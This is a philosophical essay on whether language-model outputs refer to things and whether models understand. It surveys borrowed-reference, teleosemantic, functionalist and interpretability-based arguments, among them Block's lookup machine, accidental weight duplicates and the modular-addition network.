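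*LLM-generated text is not testimony* drew many objections in its comments. One reader cared about what the words meant and thought that judging them by the process behind them licensed ad hominem attacks. That seems right for an argument that readers can check for themselves, but wrong for most of what people tell each other. Another commenter gave two examples that show the difference. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers and triple odd ones and add one. If anyone can easily check the number, it is just as valuable when it comes from a model. The second is a collection of interviews with Vietnam veterans about abuses they witnessed. If a model made the interviews up, they are worthless, even if no reader could have told.

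Others disputed the essay's claims about models. TsviBT had written that no mind behind the text corrects itself or gathers new information, and a commenter replied that GPT-5 does both when given a hard enough problem. TsviBT answered that models lack the deeper processes that create new concepts, as in original science. New proofs by models have made that answer harder to defend.

But a reader can accept TsviBT's advice about publishing and still believe that models understand what they write. As one commenter pointed out, even if models have minds, what they write is not the testimony of the person who posts it. The same is true of what a human ghostwriter writes, though the ghostwriter may understand the subject much better than the client does.

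The veterans' interviews don't depend on understanding either. A soldier is a witness to the battle he fought in because he was there, even if he misunderstood it, and a historian doesn't become a witness by understanding it far better. Testimony about events therefore needs something like causal encounter, whether or not understanding does. A model that has only read about stoves may be able to explain why a burner stays hot after someone turns it off, but it can't report that the one in your kitchen is hot now. If someone connected the model to a temperature sensor on that burner, it could, and you could act on the report without deciding whether the model understood it.

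## The view that training connects a model to the world

People can talk about Albert Einstein without having met him or knowing much about him. Someone who believes only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is wrong, but is still referring to Einstein. Words may therefore need much less contact with things than the example of a child and a hot stove suggests. Several philosophers accept that words need a history connecting them to things, and argue that training gives a language model's words such a history.

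The name "Einstein" might reach a model's output like this:

1. In 1879 a couple in the German city of Ulm named their baby Albert Einstein.
2. They talked about him to other people, who passed the name on. Eventually it reached journalists, physicists and biographers, who wrote about him.
3. Developers collected their writing and trained a network to predict it.
4. Workers compared the network's answers to questions, and further training strengthened the kinds of answer they preferred.
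5. A user asks where Einstein was born, and the model replies, "Einstein was born in Ulm."

Philosophers who think that the name in this reply refers to the man from Ulm explain this in two main ways. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen say that the model borrows the reference from the people who wrote the training text, an idea Koch also develops in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that training gives states inside the model the function of carrying information about the world.

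*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) places both explanations among five positions. It distinguishes *inferential semantics*, how pieces of text relate to each other (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from *referential semantics*, how words relate to things.

| What language models have | Who says so, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|
| Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller |
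| Inferential semantics only | Rapaport |
| Both kinds, because models contain world models | Søgaard's own earlier work |
| Both kinds, because models belong to chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Inferential semantics, plus referential semantics only in chatbots trained on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard suspects that the first two groups mostly agree. Anyone who denied models even inferential semantics would have to say that the models had memorised every inference they make, but most models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text. His own view is a sixth position that combines the third and fourth rows. Inner world models may determine what colour words refer to, while proper names depend more on chains of communication. If so, "Einstein" is a favourable example for borrowed reference, and conclusions drawn from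 it may not apply to "red".

### Borrowing a name

The idea of borrowed reference comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. In his account, people first fix what a name refers to, usually by giving it to someone who is present. The name then spreads from speaker to speaker, and later speakers can use it to refer to the same person even if they can't identify him. Someone who has only heard the name "Feynman" may be unable to tell Richard Feynman from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, but still refers to Feynman when using the name.

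Koch adapts one of Kripke's arguments against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. In Koch's version, Martha has been living with an isolated community in the South Pacific and had never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist told her that Obama was not born in the United States. If she repeats this or asks who Obama is, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

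Mandelkern and Linzen use a similar case. Luke reads an article that says only "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved this, so when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that sceptics such as Bender and Koller, who said that text contains only linguistic form, have misdescribed what models learn from. They reply that the text consists of "strings of symbols with certain natural histories that connect them to their referents" (quoted in Ostertag, *Language Models and Externalism*). They say only that this history may be enough, because they leave open whether a model also needs some minimal intention to use words as its community does.

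Koch tries to close that gap. Kripke held that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she has not borrowed the emperor's name. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so they can't intend anything. But he thinks the intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. People mostly say "Obama" without any thought of matching earlier uses, and they still refer to him as long as they don't decide to use the name differently. In a model, design serves the same purpose as the intention, because training makes the model use names as its training text does. Koch adds that the argument would not apply to a system trained to use words deviantly.

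Koch's claim is about *semantic reference*, what a word refers to in a language. This can differ from *speaker's reference*, what someone means to talk about. A woman who admires a neighbour's wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful" is talking about the wolfhound, though her word refers to deerhounds. Koch leaves open whether models refer in the speaker's sense. He wants to show that their outputs differ from those of a random letter generator. If such a generator happened to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", he thinks the result would not be a sentence of English.

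Other theories of language can support borrowed reference too. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with its bearer and can add to what the community knows about him, and consumers, who only draw on what producers have supplied. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a text-only model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans required consumers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, so applying his account to models means dropping this requirement. On Millikan's theory, people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and a new use gets its meaning from this line of earlier uses, whatever the speaker is thinking. A model's output continues such a line, unlike an ant's track.

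All of these arguments are about individual words, so they don't show that a system could borrow its whole vocabulary. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met people, and Davidson thought language needed a foundation in direct connections of this kind. This worry is stronger for understanding than for semantic reference, since the names in a phone book refer to people even though a book can't meet anyone.

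### Where the chain might break

Ostertag thinks that a word's history matters but can't settle by itself what the word refers to. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to the liquid on Twin Earth. It doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every sample of water contains oxygen, so the word's history involves both. Ordinary speakers may defer to chemists, but that doesn't settle the reference either, because chemists don't apply the word only to pure samples of H₂O. They also ask for a glass of water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment.

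Names have the same problem, since every event that connected the name "Einstein" to a baby in 1879 also connected it to the baby's head. So history alone doesn't determine what a name refers to. His parents and their friends presumably supplied whatever else made the name apply to the whole baby, but later speakers have not had to supply it again. Luke does nothing to ensure that "Peano" refers to all of Peano. If people can borrow a name without solving Ostertag's problem, perhaps a model can too.

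Ostertag also objects that a model may be unable to borrow a name's reference. According to Kripke, a causal chain passes a name along only if each new speaker intends to keep its reference. If Kripke was right, the chain from Ulm breaks when developers train the network, unless the network can have such intentions, which Ostertag doubts. But he accepts that if models do have them, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, nothing in principle prevents the models' words from referring.

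Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, rejects the idea that design can replace intention. Koch says that developers build models to use words "in just the same way" as the training text. Green answers that the text may include someone describing a beach ball in front of her as red, and someone else apologising. A model without perception can't do what the first person did, and if it has no mental states, as Koch assumes, it can't apologise either. Koch's wording is therefore too strong, but he probably needs only the narrower claim that a model's use of a name is consistent with earlier uses.

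Green still agrees that the name in the output refers. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, which is producing words as words of a certain language and in accordance with its grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb. The words would still mean that the dog barks, and he would have said something true or false without knowing what. Dust that settled on the floor in the shape of those letters would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it fell. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings, including words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming something. He takes no position on whether the models grasp any of these meanings.

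But grammar can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a network learned an invented language that had an elaborate grammar but whose words had never stood for anything. The network would be just as sensitive to grammar, but its words would refer to nothing. "Mbwa" refers to dogs because Swahili speakers use it for dogs. So Green's argument also depends on the history of the language, but it doesn't require the model to intend to continue that history.

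Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks the chain does break in training but the name refers anyway. He argues that training uses people's writing only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books were about. The output refers because of the purpose of the people who designed the system. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. A message from their bank to "Samuel" refers to one of them and not the other, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Likewise, he says, OpenAI's developers designed ChatGPT to give true answers to questions, so its answers can be true or false.

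The comparison with counting is misleading. The network predicts "Ulm" after "Einstein was born in" because writers correctly reported his birthplace, whereas the number of "and"s in a book doesn't depend on the book's accuracy. Wheeler also supports his description of training with ChatGPT's explanations of how it works, but these are mostly summaries of published material and can't settle a dispute about reference.

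On his account, whether a network's output is a statement also depends heavily on what the developers wanted. Suppose two teams train identical networks on the same text, one to answer questions and the other to compress files. On Wheeler's view, "Einstein was born in Ulm" might be a true statement when the first network produces it but not a statement when the second does. He might accept this, since he already says that an accidental duplicate of a language model, like Swampman in the human case, would not be saying anything true.

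### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. In Søgaard's classification, they belong with Searle and with Bender and Koller.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about, even though her listeners reasonably interpreted it differently. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker means that he is tall for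 his age.

Names can be ambiguous in the same way. "Einstein loved Mozart" could be about the physicist, who played Mozart on the violin, or about Alfred Einstein, a musicologist who wrote a book about the composer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument implies that if a model produces the sentence without intending to talk about either man, nothing determines which one the sentence is about.

By themselves, such cases would show only that some outputs have no definite meaning, which Green accepts. If a model's training text often uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the surrounding words will usually show which one an output is about, but occasionally nothing will. Green points out that people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it, and nobody concludes that all their words are meaningless.

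Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Any string of marks could have belonged to many different languages, and a community's conventions give it its meaning. But for a speaker's words to have that meaning, the speaker must be following that community's conventions and not another's. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and about part of a car in British English. They argue that following a convention takes beliefs about what words mean and an intention to express something. They agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, but think he can only because he intends to defer to other speakers.

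These beliefs and intentions need not be conscious or sophisticated. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, an implicit belief about some system requires only inner units that correspond to the things in it and vary as they do. An implicit intention requires only that a thought explain what the speaker says. Whether a model has them is therefore partly a question of fact. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it does not, partly because a model's tokens are often not meaningful words, and partly because it picks each one with some randomness. They add that when asked how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University, Sita remembers which train goes there, while a model has no memories of either place and calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

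But a model might calculate likely tokens by using stored information about the subway, and its training procedure doesn't show whether it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true only of the network's initial vector. Later layers adjust it to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. An inner state that differs between the two meanings and affects what the model writes next looks like a candidate for the kind of implicit intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe.

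They accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, so their conclusion is also less drastic than it sounds. A user who reads "Einstein was born in Ulm" can learn where Einstein was born, even if the sentence means something only to the user.

### Training as a kind of selection

The second explanation is that training connects a model to the world, rather than that the model is one more speaker in a chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the *vector grounding problem*, their name for the version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem that arises for neural networks. A network turns words into vectors and those vectors into more vectors, and it isn't obvious how any of these numbers could be about Einstein. They also make Bender and Koller's octopus story a harder case for their own view by supposing that the two islanders never notice the octopus.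 Its messages still seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

They think that part of the confusion comes from using "grounding" for at least five different things:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to something in the world, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a concept to representations of sensations and movements. "Football" might be linked to the movement of kicking and the sound of the ball.
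- **Relational grounding** connects words to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried".
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that people do in a conversation to make sure they have understood each other.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of information. In the 1970s, a medical program called MYCIN looked up patients' symptoms in a collection of rules about blood infections.

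Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, in which a model's states refer to things in the world, solves the problem. Harnad's sensorimotor solution connected the word "horse" to inner copies of sensory patterns. But those copies are representations too, and something has to make them about horses, so a camera doesn't guarantee that a model's states refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only model might have referential grounding, while a model also trained on pictures might lack it.

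They take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. An inner state must carry information about something because of causal connections to it, and a selection process must have given the state the function of carrying that information. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that the latest version of their argument does not require direct causal contact. This makes the first condition fairly easy to meet. Writers said that Einstein was born in Ulm because he was, and the network predicts "Ulm" because they said so. People get their information about Aristotle in much the same way.

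The second condition is harder for a model to meet. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that predicting text involves only relations between words, so pretraining can't give a network functions that concern anything else. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback can. Suppose a network is asked where Einstein was born and sometimes answers "Ulm" and sometimes "Vienna". A worker looks up the answer and prefers "Ulm", and training strengthens the inner states that produced it. If those states produced "Ulm" because they carried information about Einstein's birthplace, carrying that information becomes their function, much as Dretske's bird acquired a state with the function of indicating berries. If the network later says "Vienna", it has made a mistake by a standard that its training established.

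Even if no worker ever checked an answer about Einstein's birthplace, feedback on thousands of other questions might favour states that carry accurate information in general. The honeybee's dance has a similarly general function, since it works even for meadows no bee had visited before.

Coelho Mollo and Millière mention two other ways a model might acquire such functions. Pretraining alone might be enough in limited domains, such as a board game whose moves appear in the text. Worked examples in a prompt might also set a temporary standard of success that goes beyond predicting the next word. So Søgaard's map is a little too strict in showing them as allowing only chatbots trained on feedback to refer.

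Søgaard objects that their view treats identical models differently. If a pretrained model were so good that human feedback didn't change it, a copy made before the feedback would not refer to Einstein, while the model that went through the feedback would, even though every weight is the same. Developers copy models constantly, so some copies would refer and others would not, depending only on when someone made them.

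A defender can say that selection sometimes preserves things without changing them. Natural selection still acts on eyes when it removes animals whose eyes are worse, and feedback that would have changed a worse model does something similar. This explains how unchanged weights could gain a function, but an identical copy saved earlier would still lack it. Anyone who accepts teleosemantics already has to accept such differences between duplicates, since Swampman differs from Davidson only in his history. The differences are harder to ignore with AI models because identical copies of them actually exist.

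It would also be surprising if a model's connection to the world came entirely from feedback. Most of what a chatbot can say about Einstein comes from pretraining, and GPT-3 wrote apparently meaningful text before anyone trained it on human preferences. A teleosemanticist can reply that what feedback training selected for matters, however brief the training was. But workers reward the answers they believe. If most of them thought that Einstein had invented the atomic bomb, feedback would strengthen that answer. So the model's inner states may have the function of tracking facts about Einstein, or only of tracking what workers will accept. The same difficulty arose with Dretske's magnetic bacteria.

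### A history borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu replied in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) that teleosemantics works for animals because their success depends on the things they track. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry. A language model succeeds when it produces the right words, and the people who rate those words are the ones who know about the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history is borrowed from the raters. Its causal connection to things is also inherited, because it runs through people who dealt with those things, while the frog responds to flies directly.

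A borrowed selection history is not necessarily a defect. When a handler trains a dog to find explosives, she decides which alerts earn a treat, and the dog doesn't benefit from the explosives themselves. Its alert still indicates explosives, and it makes a mistake when it alerts to an empty suitcase. But the dog can smell explosives, so Cojocariu's other complaint, that a model's causal connection to the world is inherited, is more serious, at least for words like "dog" or "fire". For "Einstein", almost everyone's connection is now inherited, because few people who met him are still alive.

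Cojocariu has a deeper reason for rejecting the argument. He thinks that other philosophers have asked how words connect to things when they should have started with creatures that have no words. A cat hunting a mouse is already in close touch with it. A child has seen, stroked and perhaps been scratched by cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word doesn't have to connect her to cats. It only has to fit in with a connection that she already has. In his account, a child comes to refer to dogs in four stages:

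1. Her encounters with dogs leave a lasting pattern of experience, which he writes as {dog}.
2. She learns to say "dog" when she meets one.
3. She also learns to use the word among other words, as in "Dogs are mammals".
4. She can coordinate the two uses, and this coordination is what reference is.

Cojocariu says that these stages can't occur in any other order, and that a model has only the use of words among other words. That places him closest to Rapaport on Søgaard's map. He also thinks that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. In his view, Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions don't show that a model lacks anything, because they never mention experience.

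Defenders of these conditions would say that they leave out experience because reference doesn't depend on it. Cojocariu describes how children acquire words, but to show that nothing could refer in any other way, he needs to show that experience is part of reference and not just how people come to refer. Names are also a problem for him, because nobody has to meet Einstein to refer to him. The pattern of experience behind "Einstein" must therefore come from encounters with other people and things. Cojocariu can reply that a model has had no such encounters. That is more plausible than requiring an encounter for every word, but it makes his case depend on the disputed idea that a vocabulary can't be borrowed as a whole.

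### Would reference show understanding?

Luke refers to Peano but understands nothing about Peano's mathematics. The easier it is to refer to something, the weaker reference is as evidence of understanding, and most of the philosophers who think that a model's words refer don't claim that the model understands them. Wheeler says that whether a model understands is irrelevant to whether its output is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounded inner states may be a crucial step toward understanding but are unlikely to be enough.

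*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, it rules out the objection that a model doesn't understand stoves because its inner states are about nothing. The arguments for borrowed reference don't rule this out, because they concern the words in the output. The bank's email refers to Samuel, but nobody would infer that the bank's computer has thoughts about him.

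Neither explanation implies that a model has had a causal encounter with Einstein or a stove, because neither Einstein nor a stove has ever responded to anything the model did. The workers who rated its answers did respond, but to its words. So a defender of the necessity claim can accept that the name in the output refers to Einstein and still hold that understanding requires more than a secondhand connection to the world.

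There is also reason to doubt that this kind of reference helps a model understand anything. If reference depends on history, an accidental duplicate of the model would refer to nobody when it used the name "Einstein". But it would give exactly the same explanation of why moving clocks run slow, and it would do just as well on a new problem about clocks. Setting that problem would be a better test of whether either system understood relativity than tracing the history of the name.

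## The view that understanding depends on present organisation, not origin

A trained model and its accidental duplicate would be equally useful for solving a problem about moving clocks, and *functionalists* see no reason to credit only one of them with understanding. They define a mental state by what causes it, which other states it leads to and how it affects behaviour. On this view, a model understands relativity if its inner states now play the role that a physicist's understanding plays, however they came to do so. This rules out the necessity claim but leaves the route claim open, since training or experience might still be the only workable way to organise such a system.

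### A machine that looks everything up

Functionalism differs from the view that only behaviour matters, though the two are easy to confuse. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows the difference. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour of typing. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on for the hour. The judge couldn't tell it from a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

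Nobody could build this machine. If a judge typed only 20 remarks and chose each from 1,000 possibilities, the list would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle. The machine is like LOOK-UP, the program that predicts falls from a table, except that its table has no gaps for a new question to expose. An ability-based account therefore seems to imply that it understands stoves. A functionalist can say that it doesn't, because the entries in its table don't interact. Its answer about whether a burner is hot has nothing to do with its answer about whether the burner would melt a spoon.

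So inner process can matter even when behaviour is perfect, but it doesn't follow that history matters. Suppose a robot spent years in kitchens, touching burners and talking to cooks, and stored every exchange. If it only ever looked up the entry that matched its situation, it would have a long history of causal contact with stoves and still wouldn't seem to understand them. A defender of the necessity claim can agree, since they don't claim that history is enough. To find out whether understanding needs a history, we have to consider the opposite case, a system with the right organisation and no history.

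Some philosophers reject Block's verdict on the machine. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an artefact could have a conscious, intelligent mind if its input-output architecture were comparable to a human brain's, whatever its internal structure. Most of the disagreement about language models, though, assumes that internal structure matters. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that people who think models only match surface patterns are treating them as approximations of Block's machine. A model with 375 billion weights is too small to store Block's table, but the comparison has some basis because the model can memorise some of its training text word for word.

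### Two models with the same weights

In principle, a series of electrical faults could leave a blank computer's memory holding exactly the same weights as a trained model. This won't happen in practice, because a model with 375 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 6 trillion bits. If it did, the two would give the same answer to every prompt, provided they used the same random numbers to choose tokens, and they would go through the same inner states on the way. They would also change in the same way if researchers edited the same weights in both or trained both further on the same data. So if only the trained model understands stoves, that difference doesn't explain any answer, mistake or other result that researchers could get by testing the two.

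The best reply is that history explains why the trained model gets things right. If Einstein had been born in Vienna instead of Ulm, people would have written that, and training would have produced a model that answered "Vienna". The accidental model would still have answered "Ulm", because the electrical faults that produced it had nothing to do with Einstein.

Teleosemanticists add that training gives a model's states their functions, and that these functions determine what counts as a mistake. The accidental model's states have no such functions, so on this view it can't get anything right or wrong.

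A functionalist can accept much of the point about Einstein. On most accounts, a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge, so perhaps the accidental model doesn't know where Einstein was born. But understanding may be more compatible with luck than knowledge is. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that someone could understand a period of Comanche history even if her information about it was correct only by luck, as long as she grasped how the events fitted together. The point about mistakes is less convincing, because on a rival view that Beckmann and Queloz report, having a concept requires only that other people can assess how one uses it. Users would correct the accidental model for saying "Vienna" just as they would correct the trained one.

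Fixed weights cause a further problem for the historical view. Davidson believed that Swampman would come to have thoughts in time, and Swampman's brain would change as he dealt with people and things. But a model's weights stay the same while people use it. If a year of use were enough history to give the accidental model understanding, it would have come to understand stoves without any change in its weights. If use doesn't count as history, the model could advise millions of cooks and never understand what it told them. Both results are harder to accept than the claim that Swampman needs time, though neither refutes the historical view.

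### Thinkers that have never sensed anything

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that a being could think even if it had never been able to sense anything. This *pure thinker* has no sight, touch, bodily sensation or mental images. It resembles the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers begins with arithmetic, where a pure thinker might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

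He argues that we can conceive of such a being, and that what we can conceive is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in several theories of the mind, but finds only weak versions of those theories plausible. Some concepts, such as *red*, may depend on the senses, and others, such as *water*, on the surroundings, but nobody has shown that the concept *two* depends on either.

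Defenders of teleosemantics will distrust this argument, because people could once conceive of water that wasn't H₂O. Chalmers considers whether thinking might have a hidden essence, as water does. Beings that lacked this essence but met every other condition would then be "schminking", which he thinks would be in many ways as good as thinking. His view is reasonable if the question is what a system can work out, but it won't satisfy someone who says that a schminker's states are about nothing.

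Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp *red* or *walking*, and probably couldn't think about Barack Obama, since nothing would connect it to him. If it could receive and send text, it could learn about Obama from what people wrote. Two physically identical beings of this kind, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would use "water" to refer to different liquids. Functionalists should therefore concede that the trained model and its accidental duplicate may differ in what their words refer to, even if they understand equally well how water behaves.

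Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think. He also considers his pure thinkers conscious, so someone who believes that understanding requires consciousness can accept that pure thinkers are possible and still deny that any existing model understands.

### Beliefs, desires and actions

Functionalists usually define beliefs and desires together, by the way they combine to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly ask whether models have inner states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. For representation, they collect five conditions from different theories. The states should:

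- carry information about the world
- affect what the system does
- combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning
- stand in relations that mirror the relations between the things they represent
- owe their information-carrying role to some process of selection

Researchers can test the second condition by changing a state and checking whether the output changes. After "I ate these", a model gives "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that representation, not merely containing it.

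Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models meet all five conditions. They count training as selection, although training moves weights toward lower error and mutations are random. The accidental duplicate seems to meet the first four conditions as well as the trained model does, and to fail only the fifth. Anyone who denies that the duplicate's states represent anything is therefore relying entirely on the selection condition.

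Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about action. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its behaviour. Producing only text need not rule these out, since a person whose whole life took place in text messages would still have beliefs and desires. Models can also adjust to what happens to them. In a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses, GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder.

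A more serious worry is that small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes its goals hard to identify. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. They leave the matter open. Their evidence comes from GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period, and developers have since built agents that carry out long tasks. Those agents have far more to do, but their goals could still change whenever someone rewords a request.

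Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a bolder conclusion, and say they are not functionalists. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They argue that understanding a question goes together with having beliefs, knowledge and aims, and infer that ChatGPT has those too. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

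Cappelen and Dever spend much of their book answering objections. To critics who call a model "just" autocomplete, they reply that a van Gogh is plant pigment in oil and is still a masterpiece. To critics who treat a model's odd mistakes as proof that it has no mind, they describe imaginary aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans are mindless because humans can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago. When critics say that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs, such as a body or a connection to the world, Cappelen and Dever reply either that ChatGPT has it or that minds don't need it.

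These replies answer bad arguments well, but the starting point is weak. Someone chatting with Block's machine would also observe that it understood the question. To distinguish a language model from that machine, Cappelen and Dever would need to appeal to what happens inside the model, but they deny that studying a network's inner workings can reveal its mental states. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* also accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to see them as human. If so, the judgment that a chatbot understood a question depends partly on the observer.

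### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz do look inside. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three levels by what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

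*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can also follow changes, as when a network trained on moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the pieces. *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule.

The best example of a rule comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The sum 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right, but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. It had in effect built a small version of Block's table. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the new sums right too.

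By then it was treating each number as an angle on a circle and combining the angles with formulas from trigonometry. To add *a* and *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score that amounts to

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where *k* takes five different values. For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, the quantity a + b − c is 113, so every cosine is 1, the highest it can be. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 12 would get 0.998, which is almost as high. Larger values of *k* separate neighbouring answers better but also give high scores to some distant wrong ones. Those false peaks fall in different places for different values of *k*, so only 13 scores highly on all five.

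The network gave the same answers to its training sums before and after this change. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so another network could memorise all the answers and match this one on every input. Block's comparison could therefore be built at this scale, and examining the inside of the two networks would show which one was adding.

Large models are less tidy. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, while others work out its last digit. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", in which memorised text, rough shortcuts and general rules all contribute. They conclude that models can understand some things, but that even success on a wide range of problems doesn't show whether a model is using a general rule or many shortcuts. People use shortcuts too, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them in favour of a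 simpler explanation.

### Reasoning by imitation

Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend an intermediate position in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They argue that when a model imitates a person thinking out loud, writing down steps and revising them, the imitation is a form of reasoning because it solves problems and produces new information. On this view, reasoning is like arithmetic, which a simulation actually performs, and unlike fire, which a simulation only represents. They add that people often reason with shortcuts picked up from others without grasping the principles, and they want to drop the comparison between models and parrots.

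But Kempt and Lavie don't think the models understand. They attribute the models' odd mistakes to a lack of grounding and common sense, and suggest that models can't do strict deduction. The claim about deduction is hard to maintain now that models write proofs a computer can check. A functionalist will also ask what understanding would add to a system that can already find and correct its own errors. Kempt and Lavie can point to the remaining mistakes, but these support the weaker claim that a model's understanding is patchy.

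It is also unclear how much the written steps contribute to the model's answer. A network that writes out intermediate steps can solve some problems that it couldn't solve in a single step, because each step becomes input for the next. To that extent the text is part of the system's organisation. But Kempt and Lavie also cite an experiment in which meaningless filler did as well as written reasoning. In a case like that, the written steps could be sensible and we could still learn little from them about how the model got its answer.

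### Passing information on

In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) distinguish shallow from deep understanding. They introduce the distinction with the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. They argue that the brain's core language system achieves only shallow understanding. It recognises words and how they fit together, but it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog. Severe damage to it can leave a person's understanding of the world intact. They propose that deep understanding requires the language system to pass information to other systems that model minds, objects and places, or that handle perception and movement.

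The best evidence concerns a network of brain regions that specialises in thinking about beliefs. It becomes active when people read a story that depends on what a character believes, even if nobody asks them a question, and when they watch silent films about people's thoughts. Direct evidence for most of the other systems is still limited. Casto and colleagues also say that passing information on may not be enough, because a reader can try to picture a scene and fail.

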